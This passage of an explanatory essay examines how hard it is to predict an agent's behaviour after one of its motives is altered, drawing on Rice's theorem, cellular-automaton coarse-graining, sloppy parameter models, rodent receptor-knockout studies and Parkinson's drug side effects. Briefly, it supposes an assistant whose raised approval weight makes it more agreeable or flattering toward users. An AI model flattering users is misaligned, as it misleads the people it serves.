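Their definition allows for such detours. Let *T*(*n*) be the time the fastest simulation takes to reach row *n*. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that can compute row *n*, for any *n*, must produce a series of intermediate results along the way, each close to the corresponding row. An intermediate result is close to row *i* if a fixed conversion program can turn it into row *i* in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average time per row, as *i* grows.

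They then prove that no program can reach the rows of an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the best simulation. Any supposed shortcut can be turned into a simulation by pausing it at each intermediate result, converting that result into the true row, and writing the row down before continuing. This simulation can't be faster than the best one, and the *n* conversions add a negligible amount to *T*(*n*), so the supposed shortcut must take about as long as simulating.

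Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later relaxed the time limit on conversions because the original limit left too little time even to write out a row, which takes time proportional to the row's length. The revised version also assumes that a fastest program exists. This assumption fails for some artificial problems, where for every program there is a much faster one.

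Showing that a particular system meets the definition is the difficult part, and neither paper does this for any system. Rule 30 is only a candidate, along with rule 110, the factorials and the sequence of prime numbers.

Even a proof of irreducibility would still allow some forecasts. The theorem concerns programs that work for every *n*, so it does not rule out a quick answer for one particular row. Zwirn also describes a function that equals 1 at every even step and is irreducible at the odd ones, so an irreducible system can still be easy to predict half the time. A forecaster who has a copy of the agent can always run it on a faster computer.

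### What Rice's theorem excludes

No general method can answer certain questions about programs, however much time it has. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs.

No general method can determine whether changing an agent's motives will ever affect its behaviour. Suppose an assistant runs one more step of some program *Q* each time it replies to a user. It ignores *w*, the weight it gives to approval, until *Q* finishes, after which *w* affects its replies. Raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.4 will then change the assistant's behaviour at some point if and only if *Q* finishes. Since *Q* can be any program, a general method for predicting whether a new weight will ever have an effect would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

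Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is never flattering a user. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

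The theorem rules out a method that always gives an answer, is always right and works for all programs. It does not rule out a method that answers "don't know" for some agents, makes occasional mistakes, or works only for agents built in a certain way. The theorem also does not apply to questions with a time limit. For example, a forecaster can find out whether the higher *w* will alter the assistant's replies to a given list of 1,000 messages by running both versions on the list and comparing the replies.

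It also doesn't show that any one agent is unpredictable. A particular assistant either will or won't flatter someone eventually, and a forecaster may be able to prove which, but a proof isn't guaranteed. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for every formal system of proof, some machine runs forever although the system can't prove that it does.

A frozen language model that accepts only a limited length of text has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking them all in principle. In practice, checking them would take too much computation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 pieces.

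### Proved limits and assumed ones

Computer scientists have proved that some tasks require a minimum amount of computing time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that giving programs somewhat more time always lets them do something new. For example, some tasks can be done in about *n*²(log *n*)² steps but not in about *n*² steps.

Zwirn and Delahaye apply this to universal machines, which can run any program. Speeding up a universal machine by much more than a factor of (log *n*)² would let it finish some of these tasks sooner than the theorem allows.

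The case for simulation is best proved for an assistant that will run any program a user gives it. Such an assistant is computationally universal, apart from the limits on its memory. No method can predict its exact output for every request much faster than the assistant produces it, because some requests will be tasks with no fast solution. But those tasks may be irrelevant to the forecast. Predicting that the assistant will become more agreeable, for example, doesn't require predicting the results of the programs it runs.

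Many other claims about difficulty depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. The 3-SAT puzzle asks for *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three choices to go a certain way. Planning problems often take this form, such as filling a hospital's shifts without breaking any rules. If nobody can solve such puzzles quickly, nobody can quickly predict which solution a perfect planner will choose after its goals change.

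The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially, like 1.1ⁿ. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), according to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. This is slower growth than any exponential but faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the result does not refute the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. It does mean we can no longer argue that predicting an agent must take exponential time because 3-SAT does.

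The belief that rule 30 has no shortcut has even less support, since it rests mostly on failed attempts to find one. Turing's and Rice's results and the time hierarchy theorem are proven, so they don't face the same risk of being overturned.

### A summary that keeps pace with the system

All these limits concern exact prediction, and few people want to know everything an agent will do. Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignoring the finer detail, as a weather forecaster uses pressure and temperature without following each molecule. These quantities may be easy to predict even if the detail is irreducible.

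Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the 256 rules. They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and choose a summary *S* that replaces each block with a single symbol. They then look for a second automaton, *B*, that correctly updates the symbols. If *A*ᴺ means running the original automaton for *N* steps, the requirement is

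*S*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*S*(*x*)) for every starting row *x*

Running the system and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and then running the summary. A single exception rules out a candidate summary.

Rule 146 is a cellular automaton that produces seemingly random patterns. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a cell becomes black if it and its two neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes and record a 1 if all three are black and a 0 otherwise. The recorded symbols follow rule 128, under which a symbol is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

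For the nine cells 111 110 111, three steps of rule 146 turn the middle block into 000, whose summary is 0. Summarising first gives 1, 0, 1, and one step of rule 128 then also gives 0 for the middle symbol, as required.

The summary has a third as many cells and takes a third as many steps, so running it needs about a ninth of the work. A forecaster can also predict what rule 128 will do without running either automaton, because every stretch of 1s loses one symbol at each end per step. For example, if 300 neighbouring cells, making up 100 whole blocks, are black and the blocks around them are not, there will be no completely black block left in that area after 150 steps of rule 146.

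Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 240 include rule 110, which is universal, so a system that can carry out any computation can still have a predictable summary. They regard rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal, but Zwirn and Delahaye, who use a stricter definition of irreducibility, still consider it an open case.

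Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, reports summaries for several universal automata. It also argues that the chance of finding a summary approaches certainty as the blocks get larger, because the large-scale behaviour of systems with local rules must be simple.

### What the summary leaves out

Israeli and Goldenfeld's simple summary of rule 110 records a 1 for each block with the pattern 01010 and a 0 for any other block. The pattern can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it, so after one step every symbol in the summary is 0 forever. The summary is correct, but someone who uses it can predict only that this one pattern won't occur. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found summaries that keep more detail, but these aren't much simpler than the rule itself. With blocks of 11 cells,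 the best one reduced the 2,048 possible block states by only 463.

A summary that drops only details with no effect on what happens later saves effort, but Israeli and Goldenfeld show that it is as complex as the original. To get a simple summary of a complex system, a forecaster has to drop distinctions that do affect the future. For rule 146, these include the positions of single black cells, which can never be recovered from the summary.

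Side effects may lie in that kind of detail. A summary of the engineer's office might track morale, output and the number of faults reported. Someone using it could correctly predict fewer reports but not which fault would go unreported, and the safety of a bridge may depend on which fault that is.

Someone also has to find the summary, and trying every candidate soon becomes impossible as blocks grow. A block of *N* cells has 2ᴺ states, and each state can become a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2ᴺ) candidates, or 65,536 for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop by building each candidate one block at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction. They found 56 new pairs in which one rule summarises another.

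The number of comparisons the search needed depended heavily on where it began. In one case with blocks of seven, two versions of the algorithm needed 1,353,000 and 241,000 comparisons, but Song and Grochow discovered by chance that starting with the block 1010101 cut this to 60. A good starting guess can help far more than additional computing power, though nobody knows how to make such guesses reliably.

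Rule 30 is one of the 16 rules for which neither team found a summary of any kind. Song and Grochow leave open how to prove that none exists, so these rules may have no summary, or finding one may only require larger blocks.

After an intervention, a forecaster needs a summary that fits the changed agent. The old summary may or may not survive, as changing one entry in rule 146 shows. The summary records 1 for a block of three black cells and 0 for any other block. If a white cell between two black ones now turns black (rule 178), the summary remains exact, because a completely black block can still come only from black cells. If instead a black cell with black on its left and white on its right now stays black (rule 210), the summary no longer contains enough information to determine what comes next. The starts 111 000 000 and 111 010 000 both have the summary 1, 0, 0, but after three steps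 the middle block is 111 in the first case and 110 in the second.

### When most changes hardly matter

Coarse-graining simplifies the description of an agent's behavior. A forecaster may also be able to simplify the description of a change to the agent, since many different changes to a complex system have nearly the same effect.

Suppose the engineer's need for approval combines a wish to be liked, *a*, with a dread of quarrels, *b*. The gentleness of her reviews is *a* + *b*. How often she has lunch with colleagues is 0.01(*a* − *b*), because the wish to be liked makes her seek company and the dread of quarrels makes her avoid it.

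The Jacobian, *J*, is a table of how much each output changes per unit of each parameter. Here its rows are (1, 1) for the reviews and (0.01, −0.01) for the lunches. Multiplying *J* by its own transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped, gives the sensitivity matrix:

*J*ᵀ*J* = [1.0001, 0.9999; 0.9999, 1.0001]

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, use this matrix to measure how easily an observer could tell two nearby settings of a model apart. The effects of changes along its different eigenvectors can be added up separately. For a small step of length *δ* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue *λ*, the squared changes in the outputs add up to *λδ*².

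The matrix above has an eigenvalue of 2 for raising *a* and *b* together, and 0.0002 for raising *a* while lowering *b* by the same amount. Physicists call a direction with a large eigenvalue stiff and one with a small eigenvalue sloppy. The square root of 2/0.0002 is 100, so *a* and *b* would have to change 100 times as far in the sloppy direction as in the stiff one to have the same effect on the engineer's behaviour.

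A forecaster who knows only how *a* + *b* changes can predict her reviews after any combination of changes, without knowing *a* or *b* separately. Raising *a* by 1 has the same effect on her reviews as raising *b* by 1, but raising *a* would make her go to lunch slightly more often, and raising *b* slightly less often.

The eigenvalues depend on what the forecaster measures. If lunches matter enough to be measured on a scale 100 times finer, the second output becomes *a* − *b*, both eigenvalues are 2, and neither direction is sloppy. So a side effect can seem negligible simply because the measure of behaviour gave it little weight.

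The parameters' units also matter, as Transtrum and colleagues warn. If *b* is measured in units one hundredth as large, the eigenvalues become about 1 and 0.00000004, and the stiff direction lies almost entirely along *a*, although the engineer is the same. To reduce this problem, researchers usually compare proportional changes, such as a 10% rise in each parameter.

### Stiff directions in cells and economies

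Real models can have dozens of parameters, and their eigenvalues are often even further apart. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of cellular processes, including daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could change over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the most sensitive one for the same effect. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the parameter combinations that mattered and those that didn't.

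One of these models uses 48 parameters to describe how certain rat cells respond to growth factors. After its developers fitted it to 68 measurements from 14 experiments, the plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. The model nevertheless gave usefully precise predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

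This is encouraging for predicting the effects of altering a motive, because nobody can measure all the quantities inside a person either. But it works only if the new behaviour depends on the same stiff combinations as the behaviour already observed. For example, records of the engineer's reviews would closely determine *a* + *b* but would not help predict her lunches.

Measuring the parameters one by one is a much less efficient way to predict. If a forecaster knows *a* to within 0.01 but *b* only to within 1, the forecast of *a* + *b* can be wrong by about 1. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that a single imprecise parameter often ruined a complete model's predictions.

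Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, found stiff and sloppy directions in models of whole economies. One of these models, Mark-0, has 14 parameters and simulates many firms that hire, fire, borrow and set prices by rules of thumb. Depending on the parameter values, the simulated economy settles into full employment, moderate unemployment, total unemployment or recurring crises. Physicists call such distinct kinds of behaviour phases, and an abrupt change from one to another, like water freezing, a phase transition.

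The stiffest direction in Mark-0 generally pointed towards the nearest phase transition. Starting from full employment, one step in that direction caused lasting unemployment, while a step of the same size in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. Starting from total unemployment, a step in the stiffest direction led to recurring crises.

Bouchaud (2024) explains in *Navigating through Economic Complexity* that small changes usually have small effects well inside a phase but can transform the whole system near a boundary between phases, much as changing one person's threshold for joining a riot could stop it. He says two or three combinations of parameters account for most of a model's sensitivity. If agents resemble these models, a forecaster should first find out how close the agent is to a boundary and which changes would bring it closer. Language models may be similar, since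 the side effects of steering them share a few patterns.

### One name, several directions

Changing a single motive means changing one parameter, but a stiff direction usually combines several. In the engineer's case, raising *a* alone by 1 moves her equally along the stiff and sloppy directions, and the squared changes in her behaviour add up to ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.0002 = 1.0001. Her reviews become gentler, and her lunches change too. With 50 parameters and several stiff directions, changing one parameter will usually move the agent along more than one stiff direction, and so alter several important kinds of behaviour at once.

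In the cell models, very few directions lined up with a single named parameter. Results for the economic models varied more. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between each direction and the nearest parameter, which is 1 if the direction involves that parameter alone. The cosine ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 for the stiffest direction, so the most important combination was often mainly one parameter. For the second stiffest direction in Mark-0, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. A forecaster therefore can't assume either that one parameter controls each kind of behaviour or that every kind depends on a mixture of many.

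Testing parameters one at a time can miss these combinations. It would show that *a* and *b* each strongly affect the engineer's reviews, but not that raising one and lowering the other leaves the reviews unchanged. In Mark-0, the analysis of combinations also showed that one parameter, the share of their money that households tend to spend, plays a role in phase transitions that an earlier study had missed.

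Finding the directions takes simulation. To estimate the matrix for Mark-0, Naumann-Woleske and colleagues moved each of the 14 parameters slightly up and slightly down and repeated each run with 20 different sets of random events. The 560 runs, of 30,000 steps each, took about 45 minutes on a desktop processor. The resulting matrix shows approximately how large an effect any small change to any mixture of the 14 parameters would have, without another run. It holds only near the settings where they estimated it, so a forecaster has to run the model again after a larger change or across a phase transition.

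## What happened when one motive was altered in animals and people?

Biologists usually rely on drug experiments to predict the effects of changing an animal's motives, because they can't rerun a living brain with different settings as researchers can a simulated economy. In these experiments, they stimulate or block one kind of receptor, a molecule through which cells respond to a particular chemical signal, and infer what the receptor does from the animal's behaviour. Gene editing now allows a stricter test of these inferences, because researchers can breed animals that never had the receptor.

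Some receptors strongly influence how much an animal fights, courts or cares for others, so altering one is about as close as biologists can get to altering a single motive. A receptor is not itself a motive, though, and no experiment of this kind changes one motive and nothing else.

### Hamsters without a vasopressin receptor

Vasopressin is a hormone that helps control blood pressure and water balance. It also carries signals in the brain, many of them through a receptor called V1a. Syrian hamsters are useful for studying vasopressin because both sexes defend territory aggressively and communicate by flank marking, which means rubbing scent glands on their sides against surfaces.

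*Sex Differences in the Regulation of Offensive Aggression and Dominance by Arginine-Vasopressin* (Terranova, Ferris and Albers, 2017) reviewed the drug experiments. Blocking V1a receptors in the anterior hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made male hamsters less aggressive. In females, blocking these receptors increased aggression and injecting vasopressin reduced it. Vasopressin stimulated flank marking in both sexes, also through V1a receptors.

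A team at Georgia State University then used gene editing to breed hamsters without the receptor. *CRISPR-Cas9 editing of the arginine–vasopressin V1a receptor produces paradoxical changes* (Taylor, Walton and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, and *Surprising Behavior Changes in Genetically Modified Syrian Hamsters* (Lee, 2023) compares them with what the team expected.

| Behaviour | Prediction | Result |
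|---|---|---|
| Flank marking, both sexes | Little or none | Twice as much as in normal hamsters |
| Aggression, males | Less | More |
| Aggression, females | More | More |

Lee wrote after the results were known, but these predictions follow directly from the drug findings that Terranova and colleagues had already reviewed. The one correct prediction gives them little support, because someone who guessed that every behaviour would increase would have been right all three times.

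The surprising result occurred even though the edit had worked. The team found no V1a receptors in the edited hamsters' brains, and injected vasopressin no longer raised their blood pressure. Drugs that activate the receptor made normal hamsters mark more but had no effect on the edited ones. Activating the receptor is therefore enough to produce flank marking, but hamsters can mark without the receptor. The drug experiments had shown that activation was enough, and the prediction assumed that the receptor was also necessary.

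There had been some warning signs. Terranova and colleagues noted that male mice bred without the V1a receptor were as aggressive as other mice, and suggested that a related receptor, V1b, might have taken over. They also reported that vasopressin injections in the hypothalamus made male hamsters more aggressive if they had been trained to fight, but not if they lived in stable groups. So even the drug results held only for animals with a particular history.

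Lee attributes the reversal to compensation, meaning changes elsewhere in the brain that make up for the missing receptor. Ordinary compensation would bring behaviour back towards normal, so the changes would have to overshoot to double flank marking. A forecaster would need to know both that these changes occur and how strong they are.

### Mating and maternal care

Aspesi, Sambor and colleagues (2025) later used the same line of hamsters to test new predictions in *The deletion of the arginine vasopressin 1a receptor*. They expected females without the receptor to be less sexually receptive and to take less care of their young. They compared these females with others that had one working copy of the receptor gene, and with two groups of normal females, one from their own colony and one from a commercial breeder.

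The first prediction failed on its most direct measure. When a male was present, females without the receptor adopted the mating posture as quickly, as often and for as long as normal females. Their fertility was also normal: every female that mated became pregnant except one normal female, and the number and sex ratio of pups at weaning were similar in every group. In mice, vasopressin acting through V1a helps trigger the hormone surge that leads to ovulation, so a forecast based on mice could have been wrong about fertility as well.

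Although the males were all normal hamsters from the commercial breeder, they made fewer attempts to mount females that lacked one or both copies of the gene. Aspesi and colleagues suggest that these females may have smelled different or behaved differently in ways the main measures did not detect. They noticed that the females often moved away as soon as a male paused, but the encounters varied too much for them to measure this systematically. A forecaster who looked only at the female's posture would have predicted no change in mating.

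The second prediction was correct. The researchers filmed mothers for the first four days after birth and scored four five-minute periods each day. On every day, mothers without the receptor gave less care than mothers in any other group. The difference was mainly in licking and grooming the pups, and it was clearest on the second and third days. Mothers without the receptor also walked around and burrowed more, though they spent about as much time in the nest as the other mothers.

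Earlier studies in rats, mice and voles had also linked the V1a receptor to maternal care, using several methods. Drugs that block the receptor delayed or reduced care, and mothers that licked their pups more tended to have more of the receptor in some brain regions. Agreement across methods and species doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but it supported this one more firmly than drug results in hamsters alone would have.

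### Half the genes, a different effect

In *Nonlinear and sex-specific effects of V1aR deletion on juvenile social behavior*, Aspesi, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared hamsters aged 35 or 36 days that had the normal two copies of the gene for the V1a receptor, one copy, or none. The behaviour of hamsters with one copy often did not fall halfway between that of the other two groups, as it would if behaviour changed linearly with the number of copies.

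In one experiment, 81 young hamsters each spent five minutes with a stranger of the same age and sex. Those with no copies of the gene sniffed and investigated the stranger more than normal hamsters did, but those with one copy did not. Males with one copy walked around less and groomed themselves more than normal males did.

A second experiment tested memory for scents in 61 hamsters. Each sniffed two glass slides that carried the scents of other hamsters. Twenty minutes later it met one of these scents again, alongside a new one. Hamsters usually spend longer on a new scent, so the researchers calculated

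*N* / (*N* + *F*)

where *N* is the time spent sniffing the new scent and *F* the time spent on the familiar one. A result of 0.5 means that the hamster showed no preference. Normal hamsters and those with no copies of the gene moved clearly towards the new scent, while those with one copy didn't. The good performance of the hamsters with no copies is less certain in males, because a separate comparison of sniffing times found no significant preference among them.

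In a third experiment, each hamster spent 15 minutes in the cage of a larger, aggressive one. The next day, researchers put the hamster in a new cage with another aggressor confined to a box. Males with one copy of the gene stayed further from the aggressor than normal males did, while males with no copies did not differ clearly from normal males.

Together with the results on mothers, these experiments show several different relations between the gene and behaviour.

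| Behaviour | One working copy | No working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Licking pups | About normal | Less |
| Mounting attempts received from males | Fewer | Fewer |
| Investigating a stranger, juveniles | About normal | More |
| Preferring a new scent after 20 minutes, juveniles | Impaired | Normal on the main measure |
| Avoiding an aggressor after a defeat, juvenile males | More | No clear difference |

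One copy seems to be enough for normal licking but not for normal mounting by males. For scent memory and avoidance, losing one copy had a larger effect than losing both. No single rule for scaling up or down fits all five rows. Testing only a half-sized change would not have revealed the loss of maternal care, and testing only a full-sized change might not have revealed the problems with scent memory.

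Aspesi and colleagues think a complete loss may trigger compensation during development, while a partial loss disturbs the system without triggering enough compensation to correct it. Alternatively, a partial loss may leave some brain regions with too few receptors while others keep working, which would upset the balance between them. The researchers have not measured the receptor in each brain region of hamsters with one copy of the gene, so these hamsters may not have half the usual number of receptors. The groups in each experiment also contained only 10 to 15 animals of each sex, which makes the finer contrasts uncertain.

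The effects also depended on age. Adult males without the receptor were more aggressive than normal males, but among juveniles the normal males showed more aggression. This reversal may not mean much, because fights were rare at that age and an overall aggression score showed no difference. Juveniles without the receptor also didn't show the doubling of flank marking seen in adults. A forecaster relying on the adult results would have wrongly predicted more marking and more fighting in the young.

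### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. A bonded vole prefers to huddle with its mate and often attacks strangers of the opposite sex. The hormone oxytocin appeared to be essential to this bond. Voles given oxytocin bonded in conditions where they ordinarily wouldn't, and drugs that block the oxytocin receptor prevented bonding.

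In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor. Each vole lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex, then spent three hours in an enclosure with that partner tethered at one end and a stranger at the other. Males and females from all three lines huddled longer with their partners than with the strangers, much as normal voles did.

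The results are unlikely to be an accident of one particular mutation, because the teams tested three lines. They also used two different enclosure designs. The one exception to the normal pattern was that males in one line weren't significantly more aggressive to strangers than to their partners.

The voles also raised young, which mice without the receptor can't do because they don't release milk and all their pups die. Some pups of vole mothers without the receptor survived to weaning, but these mothers weaned fewer pups per litter than normal mothers, and the pups weighed less. Parents without the receptor spent as much time in contact with their pups as normal parents did. However, this comparison leaves out six mothers, all without the receptor, because they or their partners had died, so it excludes some of the families in which the mutation may have done the most harm.

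A prediction from the drug experiments that these voles wouldn't bond would have been wrong about the target effect itself, apart from any side effects. A drug and a mutation that act on the same receptor could have such different results for several reasons.

### Why the drugs and the mutations disagree

Oxytocin and vasopressin are so alike that each can activate the other's receptors, and a drug meant to block one type of receptor might also interfere with another. If so, the drug experiments were fat-handed interventions, meaning that they affected more than their intended target.

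The drugs' unintended targets probably don't fully explain these results. Researchers have also used viruses to raise or lower the number of oxytocin receptors in particular regions of the vole brain, and the effects matched those of the drugs (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022, *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*). A virus that reduces one receptor is unlikely to share a drug's unintended targets.

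Timing may also explain the difference. The drugs and viruses mostly altered animals that had developed with a working receptor, while the mutant voles had never had one. Berendzen and Manoli describe a similar contrast in zebrafish. Reducing the activity of certain genes caused severe blood vessel defects, but fish that lacked the genes from the start looked normal. For one of these genes, researchers found that other genes had become more active in fish born without it, but not in fish whose gene they had suppressed later.

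Canalisation is the tendency of development to reach the same result despite differences in genes or surroundings. If forming pairs is important enough to prairie voles, evolution may have favoured brains that can develop the ability in more than one way. Berendzen and colleagues looked for direct signs of compensation and found no increase in the production of oxytocin or vasopressin, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes.

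Redundancy is a third possibility. Unlike compensation, it relies on a backup that already exists in a normal animal and doesn't develop in response to the loss. For example, oxytocin might also support bonding through the vasopressin receptor. But redundancy alone doesn't easily explain the drug results, because blocking one route shouldn't prevent bonding in a normal adult that already has an adequate second route. The explanation works better if the drugs block both routes, or if the second route is slower.

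Researchers could separate some of these explanations by removing the receptor from adult voles. If the voles then failed to bond, the most likely explanation for bonding in the mutants would be compensation during development. If they still bonded, a problem with the drugs or a backup mechanism already present in normal voles would be more likely. Breeding voles without both the oxytocin and the vasopressin receptor would test whether one receptor can substitute for the other.

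Timing can also matter within a single day. In *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024) gave male voles a drug that activates the oxytocin receptor and has little effect on other receptors. Injecting it before a male spent four hours with a female helped him form a preference for her. When they injected it after the four hours, just before the test, the treated males showed no significant preference, although males given a dummy injection did.

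The researchers suggest that activating the oxytocin receptor signals that a partner is present, so a male that already has this signal may have less reason to seek out his mate. The groups were small, with nine treated males and eight others in the second experiment, but the result fits the hypothesis that the receptor functions differently while a bond is forming than after it has formed. If so, the prediction that more oxytocin signalling increases attachment would be wrong for an animal tested after it has bonded.

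### The subtler deficits

Later experiments showed that the mutant voles weren't as normal as they had first seemed. According to a reviewer's summary of *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, the mutants huddled less with their partners and showed a weaker preference for them after a shorter time together, but still formed the preference after a longer time. The journal's assessment was that the evidence was solid but larger samples would help.

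A week together may therefore have been long enough for the slower voles to catch up. Suppose a normal vole forms a full bond in one day and a mutant takes four. A test on day two would show a large difference, but if the voles were tested only on day seven, there would be none, and a correct prediction that the mutants would bond more slowly would look wrong.

*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that the early differences depend on sex. Females without the receptor were less friendly when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, and their nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was less active. Males without the receptor were friendlier than normal males when investigating unfamiliar females. Females without the receptor still became friendlier towards a partner over time.

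Voles without the receptor were also slower to form friendships with voles of the same sex, and those friendships were less stable, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*. The biologist Annaliese Beery, whose team ran the experiment, told Sanders that oxytocin affects whom voles socialize with more than how social they are. A study that measured only total time spent with other voles could easily miss a change in their choice of companions.

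Beery's team also found changes in how these voles' brains release oxytocin. Berendzen and colleagues had measured how much oxytocin the brain produced and found no increase, but those measurements could have missed a subtler change in its release. It is unknown whether this change helps the voles bond.

### A drug for movement that changed what people wanted

In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce the chemical dopamine gradually die, and movement becomes slow and stiff. Drugs called dopamine agonists relieve these symptoms by stimulating dopamine receptors directly, but some patients who took them began to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. These compulsive behaviors are called impulse control disorders.

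This intervention targeted movement, and the change in motive was a side effect. It is still a good test of foresight, because neuroscientists knew well before the main studies that dopamine is involved in reward as well as movement. A forecaster could have predicted from this that a drug acting on dopamine receptors throughout the brain might alter what patients wanted. Predicting which patients would be affected, and how many, would have been much harder.

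*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) reports that 13.6% of 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada had at least one of four impulse control disorders.

| Disorder | Share of all patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

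The disorders were present in 17.1% of patients who took a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of those who didn't. The two most common agonists had similar rates. Being younger, being unmarried, smoking and having a family history of gambling problems were also associated with higher risk. The study compared patients at one point in time and didn't assign the drugs at random, so it can't prove that the agonists caused the whole difference. But doctors have also seen these disorders in people who take the same drugs for restless legs syndrome, which makes Parkinson's disease an unlikely explanation for all of them.

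A single survey misses patients whose disorder has ended or hasn't yet begun. *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients in France over several years. Among those with no disorder at the start, an estimated 46% would develop one within five years. The figure was about 52% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. The risk rose with dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs.

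So a short trial of a dopamine agonist could have looked safe even if about half of the patients would eventually develop a disorder. Here the effect at least moved in one direction as the dose rose, unlike the effect on the hamsters' scent memory. Stopping the drug usually undid much of the damage, but it did not recover money lost to gambling.

One leading explanation is that Parkinson's disease damages the brain unevenly. Suppose dopamine signalling has fallen to 30% of normal in the regions that control movement but only to 80% in those that deal with reward. A drug that adds 50 points to both raises signalling to 80% in the movement regions and 130% in the reward regions. A dose that is right for movement is then too high for reward. Someone who knew only the brain's average dopamine level would not predict this problem.

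This explanation accounts for the general direction of the side effect, but not for why one patient gambles and another shops, or why many patients on the drugs do neither. Those outcomes probably depend on the patient's earlier habits, family history and opportunities, which a doctor can ask about before prescribing. An inexact forecast can still be useful, because doctors can warn patients and their families, look for early signs, and reduce the dose.

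### A circle of values

Psychologists have had more success with a forecast based on how motives relate to one another. Shalom Schwartz identified ten broad values that people in many countries recognise, and arranged them in a circle. Compatible values sit next to each other, and conflicting values sit on opposite sides. Benevolence, which means caring for the people one is close to, is next to universalism, which means caring for everyone and for nature. Power and achievement are on the opposite side from these two.

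| Side of the circle | Values | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Concern for others |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

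The arrangement gives a prediction for every value when one of them changes. A simple version is

change in another value = *d* × cos *θ*

where *d* is the change in the target value and *θ* is the angle between the two on the circle. The cosine is positive for values less than 90 degrees away, zero at 90 degrees and −1 on the opposite side. If someone comes to care more about benevolence, universalism should rise somewhat, power and achievement should fall, and values about a quarter of the way round should hardly change. The formula needs only the positions of the values, and no information about the person.

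Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) tested this pattern in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. In their first experiment, they led people to reconsider the importance of one set of values, then measured all the values in the circle. As the theory had predicted, compatible values became more important, conflicting values became less important, and values at right angles to them on the circle stayed the same.

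Their other experiments tested behaviour using priming, which means exposing people to words or ideas connected with a value without asking them to change it. Priming achievement made people better at puzzles and less helpful to an experimenter, and priming benevolence had the opposite effects. Priming security made people tidier and less curious, while priming self-direction made them more curious and less tidy.

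These behavioural results warrant more caution than those of the first experiment. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce several famous effects of priming on behaviour. Priming also brings a value to mind for a few minutes without necessarily changing how much a person cares about it. The first experiment is also limited because it relied on what people said about their values shortly after the researchers had tried to change them.

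Later work suggests that some changes last longer. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) asked students to complete exercises on the importance of helping people, including persuading themselves of it. Across three experiments with 142 students in total, benevolence became more important to those who did the exercises than to a comparison group. They also became more willing to volunteer. The change in values appeared in both the United States and Israel and was still present after four weeks, which is too long for a passing mood but short compared with the years over which the Parkinson's patients developed their disorders.

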